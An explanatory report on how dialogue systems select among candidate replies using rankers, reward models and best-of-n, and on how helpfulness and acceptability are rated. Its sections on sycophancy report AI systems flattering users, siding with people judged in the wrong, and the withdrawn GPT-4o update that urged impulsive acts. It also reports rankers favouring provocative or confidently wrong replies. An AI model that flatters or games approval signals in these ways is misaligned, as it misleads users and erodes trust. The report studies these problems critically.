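# Choosing between candidate replies in dialogue systems: helpfulness, acceptability and the trade-off between them

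## How a dialogue system chooses between candidate replies

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, such as a customer-service bot, a voice assistant or a general chatbot like ChatGPT. Before it sends a reply, the system can produce several possible ones, called candidate replies. A scoring model, usually a separate neural network, gives each candidate a number, and the system sends the candidate with the highest number. This report calls this method top-score selection.

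Choosing the reply with the highest score can go wrong in two ways. The highest-scoring reply may not be the most helpful one, meaning the one that best serves what the user needs. Or the most helpful reply may be unacceptable, meaning that it falls short of the minimum standard for sending it at all. Helpfulness comes in degrees, while acceptability is yes or no, so a single score can't easily represent both.

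### Generate, score, select

One turn of the loop runs like this:

1. The system gathers the context, which is the conversation so far plus any standing instructions from the developer.
2. One or more generators produce candidate replies for that context. A generator may be a language model, a set of templates or a search over stored replies.
3. In many systems, filters throw out candidates with obvious defects.
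4. The scoring model takes in the context together with each remaining candidate and outputs a number.
5. The system sends the candidate with the highest number, and that reply becomes part of the context for the next turn.

*Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021) describes a voice chatbot that a University of Southern California team entered in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university-built chatbots that talk to real Alexa users. On most turns, Viola ran all its generators at once. These included the chatbot model BlenderBot, a model the team had fine-tuned on improvised theatre dialogue, and one of Amazon's own generators. Viola queried the Amazon generator five times in parallel and dropped any answer that took longer than a second. Templates added more candidates. Filters then removed replies that repeated earlier ones, contained offensive language, looped on the same phrase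 or described things only a human could do, such as going out to buy groceries. The ranker converted the conversation and each candidate into vectors and used them to calculate how well the candidate fitted the conversation. The best-fitting reply went to the speech synthesiser.

Cho and colleagues reduce the design to two requirements. At least one candidate must be good, and the ranker must choose a good one over the bad ones. The system can meet one requirement and still fail the other, since even an excellent ranker can't find a good reply when all the candidates are bad, and an excellent candidate goes unused if the ranker places a bad one above it.

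### A constructed example

This example and its scores are invented. A user tells a chatbot that they have missed two blood-pressure tablets and asks whether to take all three tonight. The system has five candidate replies. One model scores each reply for helpfulness from 0 to 1, and another estimates the probability that it is acceptable.

| Candidate | Reply | Helpfulness score | Probability of being acceptable |
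|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Yes, take all three." | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| B | "Take only tonight's dose, and here is when to call a pharmacist." | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| C | A bare refusal | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| D | A general lecture on blood pressure | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| E | "Which tablet is it?" | 0.55 | 0.96 |

A system that picks the reply with the highest helpfulness score sends A. A may score 0.85 because it plainly answers the user's yes-or-no question. It is also the reply most likely to hurt someone, because three doses at once may push blood pressure too low. The selection step does not use the last column. B scores only 0.05 lower and is very probably fine to send. The bare refusal is not the safest reply in the table, because leaving a worried patient with nothing can itself fall below the standard. A system that used both columns could combine them in several ways, which do not all select the same reply.

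### From stored replies to a model's own samples

Early systems of this kind searched a store of human-written replies and sent the best match. *Reranking Overgenerated Responses for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Hu, Vulić and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this approach with work from 2011. Training the matching model took little effort because nobody had to label data. Researchers took logged conversations between people, treated the reply someone had actually given as the right answer, and drew wrong answers at random from other conversations. But a random reply is usually about another topic, so a model can do well by detecting changes of topic and learn little else.

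In the Alexa Prize, most teams ran several generators side by side, so rankers now had to choose between candidates written for the same conversation, many of them plausible. Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*, tested whether rankers trained on automatically constructed examples could do this. They ran a chatbot inside the Alexa Prize framework and collected about 100,000 conversations. For a sample of these, they showed annotators every candidate for each turn, between five and six on average. The annotators ticked every reply that was appropriate, meaning relevant to the conversation and consistent with what the system had already said, and could tick none.

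The researchers then trained the same ranker, a small BERT-family language model, on different versions of this data. Their main measure was Recall@1, the share of turns on which the top-ranked candidate was one the annotators had ticked.

| What the ranker learned from | Recall@1 |
|---|---|
| Human-judged replies, with every appropriate one included | 0.659 |
| Human-judged replies, with one appropriate one per turn | 0.628 |
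| Synthetic negatives: replies close in meaning to the appropriate one | 0.533 |
| Synthetic negatives: the appropriate reply with some words replaced | 0.532 |
| Synthetic negatives: random replies, half from the same conversation | 0.506 |
| Synthetic negatives: random replies from other conversations | 0.488 |

The fairest comparison is between two rankers trained on the same appropriate replies but different bad ones. The ranker trained on real bad replies, which people had checked, scored 0.628, roughly ten points above the 0.533 achieved with the best synthetic substitute. Extra appropriate replies added another three points. Architecture mattered much less. A ranker that other researchers had trained on Reddit threads rose from 0.481 to 0.647 after further training on the human-judged data, and one trained on technical-support chats rose from 0.486 to 0.657. Some of the human-judged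 data's advantage surely arises because the training and test conversations shared one chatbot and one pool of annotators.

The 0.659 figure describes performance only on turns with at least one appropriate candidate. Hedayatnia and colleagues assumed that the ranker must always choose a reply, so they dropped every turn that had no appropriate candidate. In the training data, this removed 8,871 turns and left 8,046.

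Viola's team reached the same conclusion about training data from its own logs. Annotators labelled some 59,000 of its candidates good or bad, and the ranker's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 69.5% once it trained on the bad replies as well as the good. The first figure was only slightly above the 54.9% that random guessing scored, since about half the candidates were good. A version that learned from the good replies alone, with replies from other conversations as negatives, reached only 59.1%. User ratings rose from 3.361 to 3.395 out of 5 in the week after the better ranker went live, but other parts of the system were also changing, so this is weak evidence that the ranker helped.

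In *MERCY*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2023) tested 17 existing scoring models, without retraining them, on two kinds of candidates. One ranker reached a Recall@1 of 98.5% when people had written both the good replies and the deliberately bad ones. On replies that chatbots had generated in conversation with people, the same ranker scored 53.0%, the best of the 17 but close to the 48.2% from random choice. Some of the drop was due to the labels. The researchers found that crowd workers had left some good replies unticked, possibly because they were also judging how engaging a reply was. Even so, the drop is too large to assume that a ranker's test score will hold for candidates from a different source.

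### Good replies low in the list

Once a single language model could write fluent and varied replies, developers no longer needed several generators. They could sample the same model twenty times instead. A separate ranker was still useful, because the replies to which a language model assigns the highest probability tend to be dull and repetitive. Hu and colleagues point to this problem, which researchers call the likelihood trap.

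In one study, researchers used MultiWOZ, a standard collection of task-oriented conversations in which a user wants, for example, a restaurant booking. For each turn, they sampled 20 replies from an existing system and compared each with the dataset's reference reply using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. Always picking the sample closest to the reference improved the score by up to 16.2 points. This is an upper limit because it requires knowing the reference reply in advance, but it means that the samples often included much better replies, ranked well below the one the system would have sent by default.

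Ordinary response-selection models could not find the better replies among the system's 20 samples. One such model picked the true reply out of a set of random ones 77.2% of the time. But when it chose among the 20 samples, it scored 17.1 BLEU, below the 18.0 of the system's default reply, which is built by taking the most probable next word at each step. The samples differed only slightly, and the model had not learned to tell such similar replies apart from training on random negatives. So Hu and colleagues trained new rerankers on the system's own samples. They counted a sample as good if it was at least as close to the reference as the default reply was, and as bad otherwise. The best reranker of this type reached 20.0 BLEU, with most of the gain achieved by about ten candidates.

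A gain of two BLEU points is modest when sixteen were possible, and users may not notice it. Six people compared outputs on 100 dialogues each. They preferred one type of reranker's replies to the default reply 57.8% of the time. For the other type, which had the higher BLEU score, the figure was only 49.5%, about what chance would produce. Agreement between the judges was weak, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that closeness to one reference reply is a poor measure of what people want.

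### Reward models

A scoring model can learn what people want more directly from comparisons between replies. In an early large example from Microsoft, *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 133 million training pairs from Reddit. Most pairs were two replies to the same comment, one of which had drawn more responses or upvotes. Raw popularity is an unreliable measure of quality, because early comments and busy forums attract more votes regardless. They therefore compared only replies to the same comment that were posted within an hour of each other and clearly differed in votes. The resulting ranker gives a low score to "Me too!" as an answer to "I love NLP!" and higher scores to replies that offer a reason or a question. In an early case of combining two different judgements into one ranking, they ranked machine-written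 replies by multiplying this popularity score by a second model's estimate of how human the reply looks.

A reward model is trained in the same way, but on comparisons made by paid annotators instead of Reddit voters. It gives each reply a number that predicts which reply people prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard construction in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, which is much easier for them than writing an ideal reply.

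The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, including the conversation so far. The reply that the annotator preferred is y⁺ and the other is y⁻. The reward model's score for reply y to prompt x is r(x, y). The function σ turns any number into a probability: a difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training then looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

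L = −(1/m) × Σ log σ( r(xⱼ, yⱼ⁺) − r(xⱼ, yⱼ⁻) )

where m is the number of comparisons, j runs over them from 1 to m, Σ adds up the terms and log is the natural logarithm. If the model scores the preferred reply 2 points higher, that comparison adds about 0.13 to the sum before averaging. If it scores the preferred reply 2 points lower, the comparison adds about 2.13. Confident mistakes cost the most, and those are what training corrects hardest. Gao and colleagues' loss for the Reddit ranker has exactly this form.

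The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. As Liu and colleagues note, comparisons can therefore determine only relative rewards. A reward model can learn from them that B is better than D and by how much, but not whether B is good enough to send.

If A's lead of 0.05 over B in the blood-pressure example were a difference between two reward scores, the model would predict that people prefer A in about 51 comparisons out of 100, but top-score selection would send A every time.

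### Best-of-n and where developers use it

Best-of-n is top-score selection from n replies sampled from one language model. For a prompt x, the system draws replies y₁, …, yₙ independently, scores each with a reward model r, and returns the reply with the highest r(x, yᵢ). On average, the returned reply is at the n/(n+1) quantile of the model's possible replies, as ranked by the reward model. This is the 80th percentile for 4 samples, the 94th for 16 and the 98th for 64, so the first few samples improve the expected rank the most. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the trade-off as a higher expected reward in return for more computation. A larger n also makes the system more likely to sample and return a reply that the reward model overrates.

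A system can score candidates without a reward model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists methods that estimate quality from the language model's own output probabilities, and others that compare candidates in pairs in a knockout tournament. The survey also reports that, when answers can be checked, the share of problems with at least one correct sample keeps growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Selecting the correct sample is a separate problem, as it was for Viola.

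*RewardBench 2* (2025) used each of 113 reward models as a scorer to choose among 16 replies per prompt from the same language model. Reward models that did better on the benchmark also tended to choose better replies, with a correlation of 0.87. Six of the seven test sets had checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, so the result is weaker evidence about open conversation.

Developers have a system choose among candidate replies at the time of the reply mainly where a better answer justifies the extra computation. *Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using the computing equivalent of 256 samples and a learned scoring model to choose among them. Anthropic did not offer this method in its deployed product at the time. By April 2026, OpenAI was selling a related setting, GPT-5.5 Pro, which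 it describes as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 run with parallel computation at the time of the reply. Parallel computation doesn't necessarily involve picking the top-scoring reply, since a system can also take a majority vote or merge several drafts.

The other use is choosing training data, where users neither see the rejected candidates nor wait for the selection. A developer generates several replies to each prompt, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the language model on the replies kept. This is usually called rejection sampling. One experiment in *C2* (2026) used eight candidates per prompt and compared two reward models. The better reward model produced a chatbot that won 72.6% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 70.4% for the other. The fine-tuned model learns the reward model's preferences, so they shape its replies even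 when no candidates are ranked at reply time.

Meta chooses between candidate replies at scale for its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that trains Bradley–Terry reward models on annotators' rankings of how engaging replies are, which is not the same as how helpful they are. For each logged prompt, the pipeline generates k candidates, sometimes with a much larger model than Meta deploys, and keeps the highest-scoring one only if its score reaches a preset threshold. Comparisons alone don't fix the zero point of the scores, so the same threshold may mean different things for different prompts. Unlike plain top-score selection, the threshold lets the pipeline reject every candidate. That only removes one example from a training set, but in a live conversation the user would still need an answer.

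## What helpfulness means and how people rate it

A reward model predicts which reply people prefer, so its score is only as good a guide to helpfulness as those preferences are. Someone who sets out to measure helpfulness could be measuring any of three things:

- Approval: the user, or a rater standing in for the user, likes the reply on reading it.
- Informed usefulness: someone who knows the subject and has checked the reply finds it useful.
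- Later benefit: the user ends up better off for having received it.

Approval is by far the easiest of the three to collect in bulk because each rating takes seconds. Assessing informed usefulness takes an expert's time, and measuring later benefit requires a follow-up after the user has acted.

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a person who found no bins in a park, hung their rubbish on a tree and asked whether that was all right. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's chat models, took the person's side, calling their intention to clean up commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate. The top-voted human reply on Reddit explained that the park has no bins because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home.

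The person who asked would probably prefer GPT-4o's reply. Anyone who knows why the park has no bins would find the human reply more useful, because it corrects the mistake. Later benefit is harder to judge. The human reply does more good only if the person accepts it, and someone who feels scolded may hang up the next bag too. In that case, a gentler correction would have been better than either reply. Only a follow-up could show which reply did more good, and none of the rating methods below includes one.

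### How four studies measure it

Sun, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Are Akpans Trick or Treat*, give an explicit definition. (Akpans are a dessert from Benin. When the researchers asked GPT-3 for a recipe, it replied by asking whether they were playing a trick on it.) A reply is helpful only if it passes three yes-or-no tests:

1. It is relevant and coherent, meaning that it stays on topic and follows logically from the conversation. A reply that fails here is unhelpful, and the rater stops.
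2. It is useful, meaning that it addresses the question or moves the task forward.
3. It is informative, meaning that it gives specific details and not just generic remarks.

The researchers offered crowd workers a bonus for naming anything the definition had left out, but nobody added a test for about 94% of replies. This is good evidence that the definition matches people's idea of helpfulness. However, none of the three tests checks whether the information is true, so an invented akpan recipe with exact quantities could pass them all.

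For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia collected more than 40,000 comparisons between two replies. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from "much better" for one reply to "much better" for the other, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could also answer that neither reply was valid. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web to check claims but could not use a language model. The instructions told them to penalise replies in the wrong language, and to check whether code had enough comments and followed an established style. These rules bring the ratings closer to an informed judgement of usefulness, but the raters still had to guess what the stranger who asked the question needed.

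A single verdict can also make it unclear why a rater chose it. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two replies to a question about smelly gym shoes. One offers a couple of tips in two sentences, and the other lists seven steps with explanations. A rater might prefer the list for its detail or the short reply because it is quick to read. The study's raters therefore scored every reply from 1 to 5 on five separate criteria: helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. The four language models tested scored close to 5 on understandability and lowest on helpfulness and conciseness.

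In all three of these studies, the rater was someone other than the user. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had users rate the replies themselves. Their 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects of their own choosing. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it, so that one score would not anchor the next. Participants were given no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

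PRISM records approval by the person who asked, and that approval does not closely match what people say they want. Before the conversations, participants rated how important qualities such as factuality were to them. These ratings correlated only weakly with how they later rated the chosen model on the same qualities, or with the reasons they gave for choosing it. Kirk and colleagues caution that the task's design may partly explain this result.

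After the opening turn, participants rated two replies sampled from a single model, as in best-of-n. These replies were more alike, and their scores were closer. A scoring model choosing between samples from one model therefore has smaller differences in approval to work with than those found in the main comparisons between models.

### What choices, scales and behaviour record

Asking people to choose between two replies is quick, and a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which is better. But choices measure only relative quality, as do the reward scores that developers derive from them. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between replies from two models, a model's rating predicts how often it will win. Zhang and colleagues note that the rating doesn't show whether the model makes things up in 1% of its answers or in half of them. The Nvidia scale captures more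 than a simple choice, since raters can show how strongly they prefer one reply and can reject both.

Absolute ratings record how good each reply is. Kirk and colleagues point out that they can also be converted into rankings, but not the reverse. However, they are noisier, because placing a reply on a scale takes more thought than choosing between two, and one person's 70 may be another's 50. Ratings also can't distinguish between replies that all get the top score. In *HELM Instruct*, the two language models that served as raters gave most replies 5 out of 5 for understandability.

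Developers can also infer approval from implicit signals, such as whether users write back, how much they write and in what mood. These signals cost nothing to collect and come from people with a real reason for asking. But the same behaviour can have different causes. A long message may express thanks or anger, and a user may leave because the question was answered or because they gave up.

### Length and confident tone

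*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested which errors affect a text's overall rating. One group of crowd workers marked 900 texts, mostly written by language models, for ten kinds of error. Another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it far less, although a user would often be better off with a refusal than with a false answer.

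Raters also preferred longer replies, until the replies became repetitive. This preference may be partly justified, since a longer reply can contain more useful material. But a scoring model trained on such ratings can learn to reward length itself. Kirk and colleagues told the models in PRISM to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not distort the ratings.

Confidence is a clearer case, because Hosking and colleagues varied it deliberately. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if they were experts. Crowd workers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors. The three researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate. The figures exclude refusals.

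| Style of reply | Factual errors according to crowd workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two columns show opposite trends. Crowd workers thought the assertive replies had the fewest errors, but the researchers found that they had the most. The researchers checked 300 replies across five styles, or about 60 per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three replies. The gap between the crowd workers' and the researchers' figures is much too large for the small sample to explain. The cautious replies may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

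Overall quality scores also correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68). On its own this is weaker evidence of bias, because good replies may sound more confident. Together with the table, though, it gives developers good reason to worry. If raters like confident replies and miss the errors in them, choosing the top-scored candidate will tend to favor confident replies even when they are wrong.

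### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than is warranted. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the preference data. They took 15,000 comparisons in which people had picked the more helpful of two replies and had GPT-4 describe how the replies differed on 23 features. A simple statistical model using only these features predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

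They then used best-of-n to see what happens when a system selects by such preferences. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, chose among up to 32 samples. As n grew, the selected replies became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But they were consistently more sycophantic than the replies the same reward model selected after reading an exchange in which the user asked for the truth.

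In a harder test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each of 266 misconceptions. On the most difficult misconceptions, the reply that the reward model selected was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A selector that always chose a truthful reply when there was one would still have returned a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic reply even though a truthful one was available. These figures aren't estimates of how often this happens in ordinary use, because the candidates came from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and Claude 2 is long out of date. But they do show that drawing more samples is not enough when the reward model scores sycophantic replies above truthful ones.

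Crowd workers did somewhat better than that. They usually preferred a correction with an explanation to a persuasive reply that confirmed the misconception, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They also had an easier job than a real user, because they didn't hold the mistaken belief themselves.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the source of the park case, came closer to measuring later benefit. The researchers first compared how 11 models and people responded to requests for advice, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

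They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had sided against them, and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic replies made people feel 62% and 43% more in the right in the imagined disputes, and 25% more in the live chats. They also made people less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively.

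In the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants nonetheless rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% higher, both in an imagined dispute and in the live chats. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A system that selects replies by ratings or return visits would therefore choose the ones that made people less willing to make peace.

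The effect on willingness to repair was smallest in the live chats, the most realistic of the three experiments, at about half a point on a seven-point scale. Nobody had judged who was at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have been correct to feel more in the right. The researchers also asked about intentions straight after the chat, not whether participants later apologised. The evidence is strong that the advice people approve of is not always good advice, but weaker on how much harm results.

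Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, try to correct the problem by changing whose approval counts. Their method trains a model on its own candidate replies:

1. Given a user's account of a conflict, the model lists other people whom the situation affects and keeps the most relevant. For a user who wants to have AI write their conference reviews, these include the authors of the papers.
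2. The model writes a set of candidate replies. It writes some of them from the other people's points of view, because its ordinary replies mostly side with the user.
3. A frozen copy of the model simulates the user and each of the other people, and accepts or vetoes every candidate on their behalf.
4. Training then teaches the model to prefer replies that everyone accepts to replies that anyone vetoes.

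The researchers trained four openly available models in this way. After training, the models endorsed users who said they intended to cause harm 3.4% of the time, down from 34.4%, and sided with posters whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%. A model could lower both figures by criticising everybody. General advice questions are a better test because the aim there is to endorse users as often as human advisers do. On these questions, the gap between the models and people narrowed from 17.8% to 8.0%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had tuned the method on separate questions of this kind, so this figure may slightly overstate the improvement. They measured how often the models endorse users, so it is still unclear whether users end up better off.

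### Two deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

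OpenAI's checks before the launch had mostly looked good. They included an A/B test of user approval, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. People seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead because of the user data, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

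OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the damage came from the thumbs data. An experiment on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot isolates the effect of the score much better. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages BlenderBot had sent to the public, and what users wrote back, to train several rankers. Each ranker predicted one feature of the user's next message. For each conversation, a ranker chose from 20 sampled candidate replies. Crowd workers compared the chosen reply with BlenderBot's ordinary one, and a language model checked for controversial or unfriendly content. The lead in the table is the share of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the share it lost.

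| What the ranker predicted about the user's next message | Lead over the ordinary reply, in points | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranker (BlenderBot's ordinary reply) | n/a | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| There is one | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| It has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| It is positive and has at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| It is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

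When Pang and colleagues had a chatbot choose the reply most likely to get any answer at all, it became more controversial and more unfriendly, and it went off topic more often (16.0% of replies, up from 11.5%). Crowd workers liked it no better than before. The researchers suggest that provoking people is one way to get them to write back.

The ranker that predicted a long message is more troubling, because it had the largest lead among crowd workers but made the chatbot less friendly. Crowd preference alone would place it slightly above the ranker that predicted joy, although its replies were unfriendly twice as often. When the researchers excluded replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the new rankers' lead over BlenderBot's ordinary replies grew. This suggests that the signals contain useful information about quality, and that a separate check for bad behaviour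 would let a developer use more of it.

Choosing replies by predicted joy halved the share of controversial ones, but this method has risks too. Pang and colleagues note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's misfortune. A ranker that favors pleasing replies could also learn to flatter people, though the researchers did not measure this.

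### How much ratings still reveal

Ratings remain informative despite these biases. When Hosking and colleagues included replies that a model had written to a different request, crowd workers scored them below the genuine reply more than 97% of the time. Raters also agree with one another far more than they would by chance. In the table below, kappa and AC1 equal 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The different measures of agreement are not directly comparable.

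| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Whether a reply is relevant and coherent | kappa 0.61 |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether it is useful | kappa 0.79 |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether it is informative | kappa 0.68 |
| Hosking and colleagues | Whether it refuses a reasonable request | AC1 0.94 |
| Hosking and colleagues | Whether it contains a factual error | AC1 0.64 |
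| Wang and colleagues | Which of two replies is better, and by how much | weighted kappa 0.89 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five criteria, for single replies | correlation 0.48 to 0.72 |

The 0.89 is inflated, because Wang and colleagues calculated it after discarding outlying judgements and pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. The two figures from Hosking and colleagues show that people generally agree more about what they can see at a glance, such as a refusal, than about what they would have to look up. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since raters who all trust a confident tone can agree on the wrong judgement.

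Ratings are also much more reliable when averaged over many replies than when taken singly. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 as a rater, its scores for single replies correlated with those of two groups of human raters at 0.66 and 0.56. Once they averaged the scores over each set of prompts, the correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.90. Averages are good enough for deciding which of two models is better, but top-score selection relies on scores for individual replies, where the errors don't average out.

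Developers can improve the ratings by changing how they ask for them. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who checked a reply for specific errors before giving it an overall score gave those errors more weight, which moves the rating from approval towards informed usefulness. Using better-qualified raters also seems to help. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on their specialists' comparisons, and these models scored 82.4% and 73.7% on two standard tests, about ten points above the previous best. The dataset was also larger and more varied, which probably accounts for part of that gain.

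## What acceptability means and how people judge it

Ratings of helpfulness don't show whether a reply meets the minimum standard for sending it. To find that out, researchers have asked people to judge whether replies are "acceptable", "appropriate", "valid" or "safe". These words cover three different standards:

- Fit: the reply makes sense at this point in the conversation.
- Worth: the reply is good enough to be worth sending.
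- Rules: the reply breaks no rule about harm, honesty or fairness.

A reply should meet all three before a system sends it, but many datasets cover only one or two.

### Replies that meet one standard and fail another

*Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (2020) is about whether a reply fits the conversation. Its test questions mix a sensible reply with wrong ones that share a word with it. In one, a tourist asks a passer-by to take a picture, the passer-by asks which button to press, and the tourist points to it. The passer-by's sensible next line is "Do I have to focus it?", and one of the wrong ones is "But I do have ninja focus". The paper also notes that "I don't know" can be an acceptable reply in many conversations, which makes it a poor wrong answer for this kind of test. Few users would be glad to get that reply, even where it is acceptable.

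The table applies all three standards to four replies. Only the first comes from the paper.

| Reply | Fit | Worth | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "But I do have ninja focus", from the passer-by with the camera | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| "I don't know", to a question that a quick search would answer | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A convincing fake reference from a former employer, for a user who asked for one | Passes | Passes | Fails |
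| The right closing time for a shop, after the system gave the wrong one earlier | Fails a strict test | Passes | Passes |

The last row depends on how strictly a researcher defines fit. Hedayatnia and colleagues required replies to be consistent with the system's earlier ones. This rule excludes a chatbot's claim to hate dogs after it has said it loves them, but it also excludes an honest correction. A ranker trained on such labels may learn to prefer replies that stick to the system's earlier mistakes.

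Harmlessness covers only part of the third standard. The first two replies in the table would hurt nobody, but a system still shouldn't send them. Some acceptable replies carry a little risk. For example, accurate information about the dose of a strong painkiller could help someone take an overdose, but pharmacists give it out every day.

Acceptability also differs from overall quality. The reply with the fake reference may be the best written in the table, but a system should still not send it. The better of two replies may also not be good enough. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a joke and gets two. One may be less bad than the other even though neither is worth telling.

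People seem to agree more easily on a yes-or-no judgement than on a grade. In the 2020 study of fit, five crowd workers scored each reply on a five-point scale, with a separate mark for ungrammatical ones. They agreed poorly on the exact score (kappa 0.22), but kappa rose to 0.63 when the researchers reduced the scores to appropriate or not appropriate. Some of this rise is automatic, because the first calculation treated a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. Still, a kappa of 0.63 shows that people who grade replies differently can broadly agree on which ones fit.

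### Ticking and rejecting replies

The most direct way to collect such judgements is to show people every candidate and have them tick the acceptable ones. In *Weakly-Supervised Neural Response Selection from an Ensemble of Task-Specialised Dialogue Agents* (2020), an evaluator could mark any number of replies from several specialised chatbots as accurate, including none. Two annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86. If the evaluator marked none, the researchers added the dataset's reference reply to the candidates and counted it as the right choice. This let them test the selection method separately from the chatbots, but it also removed the cases in which a live system would have had nothing acceptable to send. Hedayatnia and colleagues also removed such cases, by dropping those turns.

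*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when a chatbot should let a user's stored preferences guide its answer, reports how often annotators found no acceptable reply. Two annotators independently marked every acceptable reply in 395 situations, each with four candidates. At least one annotator rejected all four candidates in 46 situations, and both did in 20. So in more than half of those 46 situations, the other annotator accepted at least one candidate. With only two annotators, this may reflect one strict person more than a general pattern.

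Another way to judge acceptability is to let people compare two replies but also reject both. Economists call this an outside option, and developers can train reward models on choices that include it. How often people use it depends on the instructions. Wang and colleagues reserved "neither response is valid" for egregious cases, in which both replies would score 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness. Raters had to choose one if both could be better but followed the prompt without a critical error, so the standard for an acceptable reply was very low.

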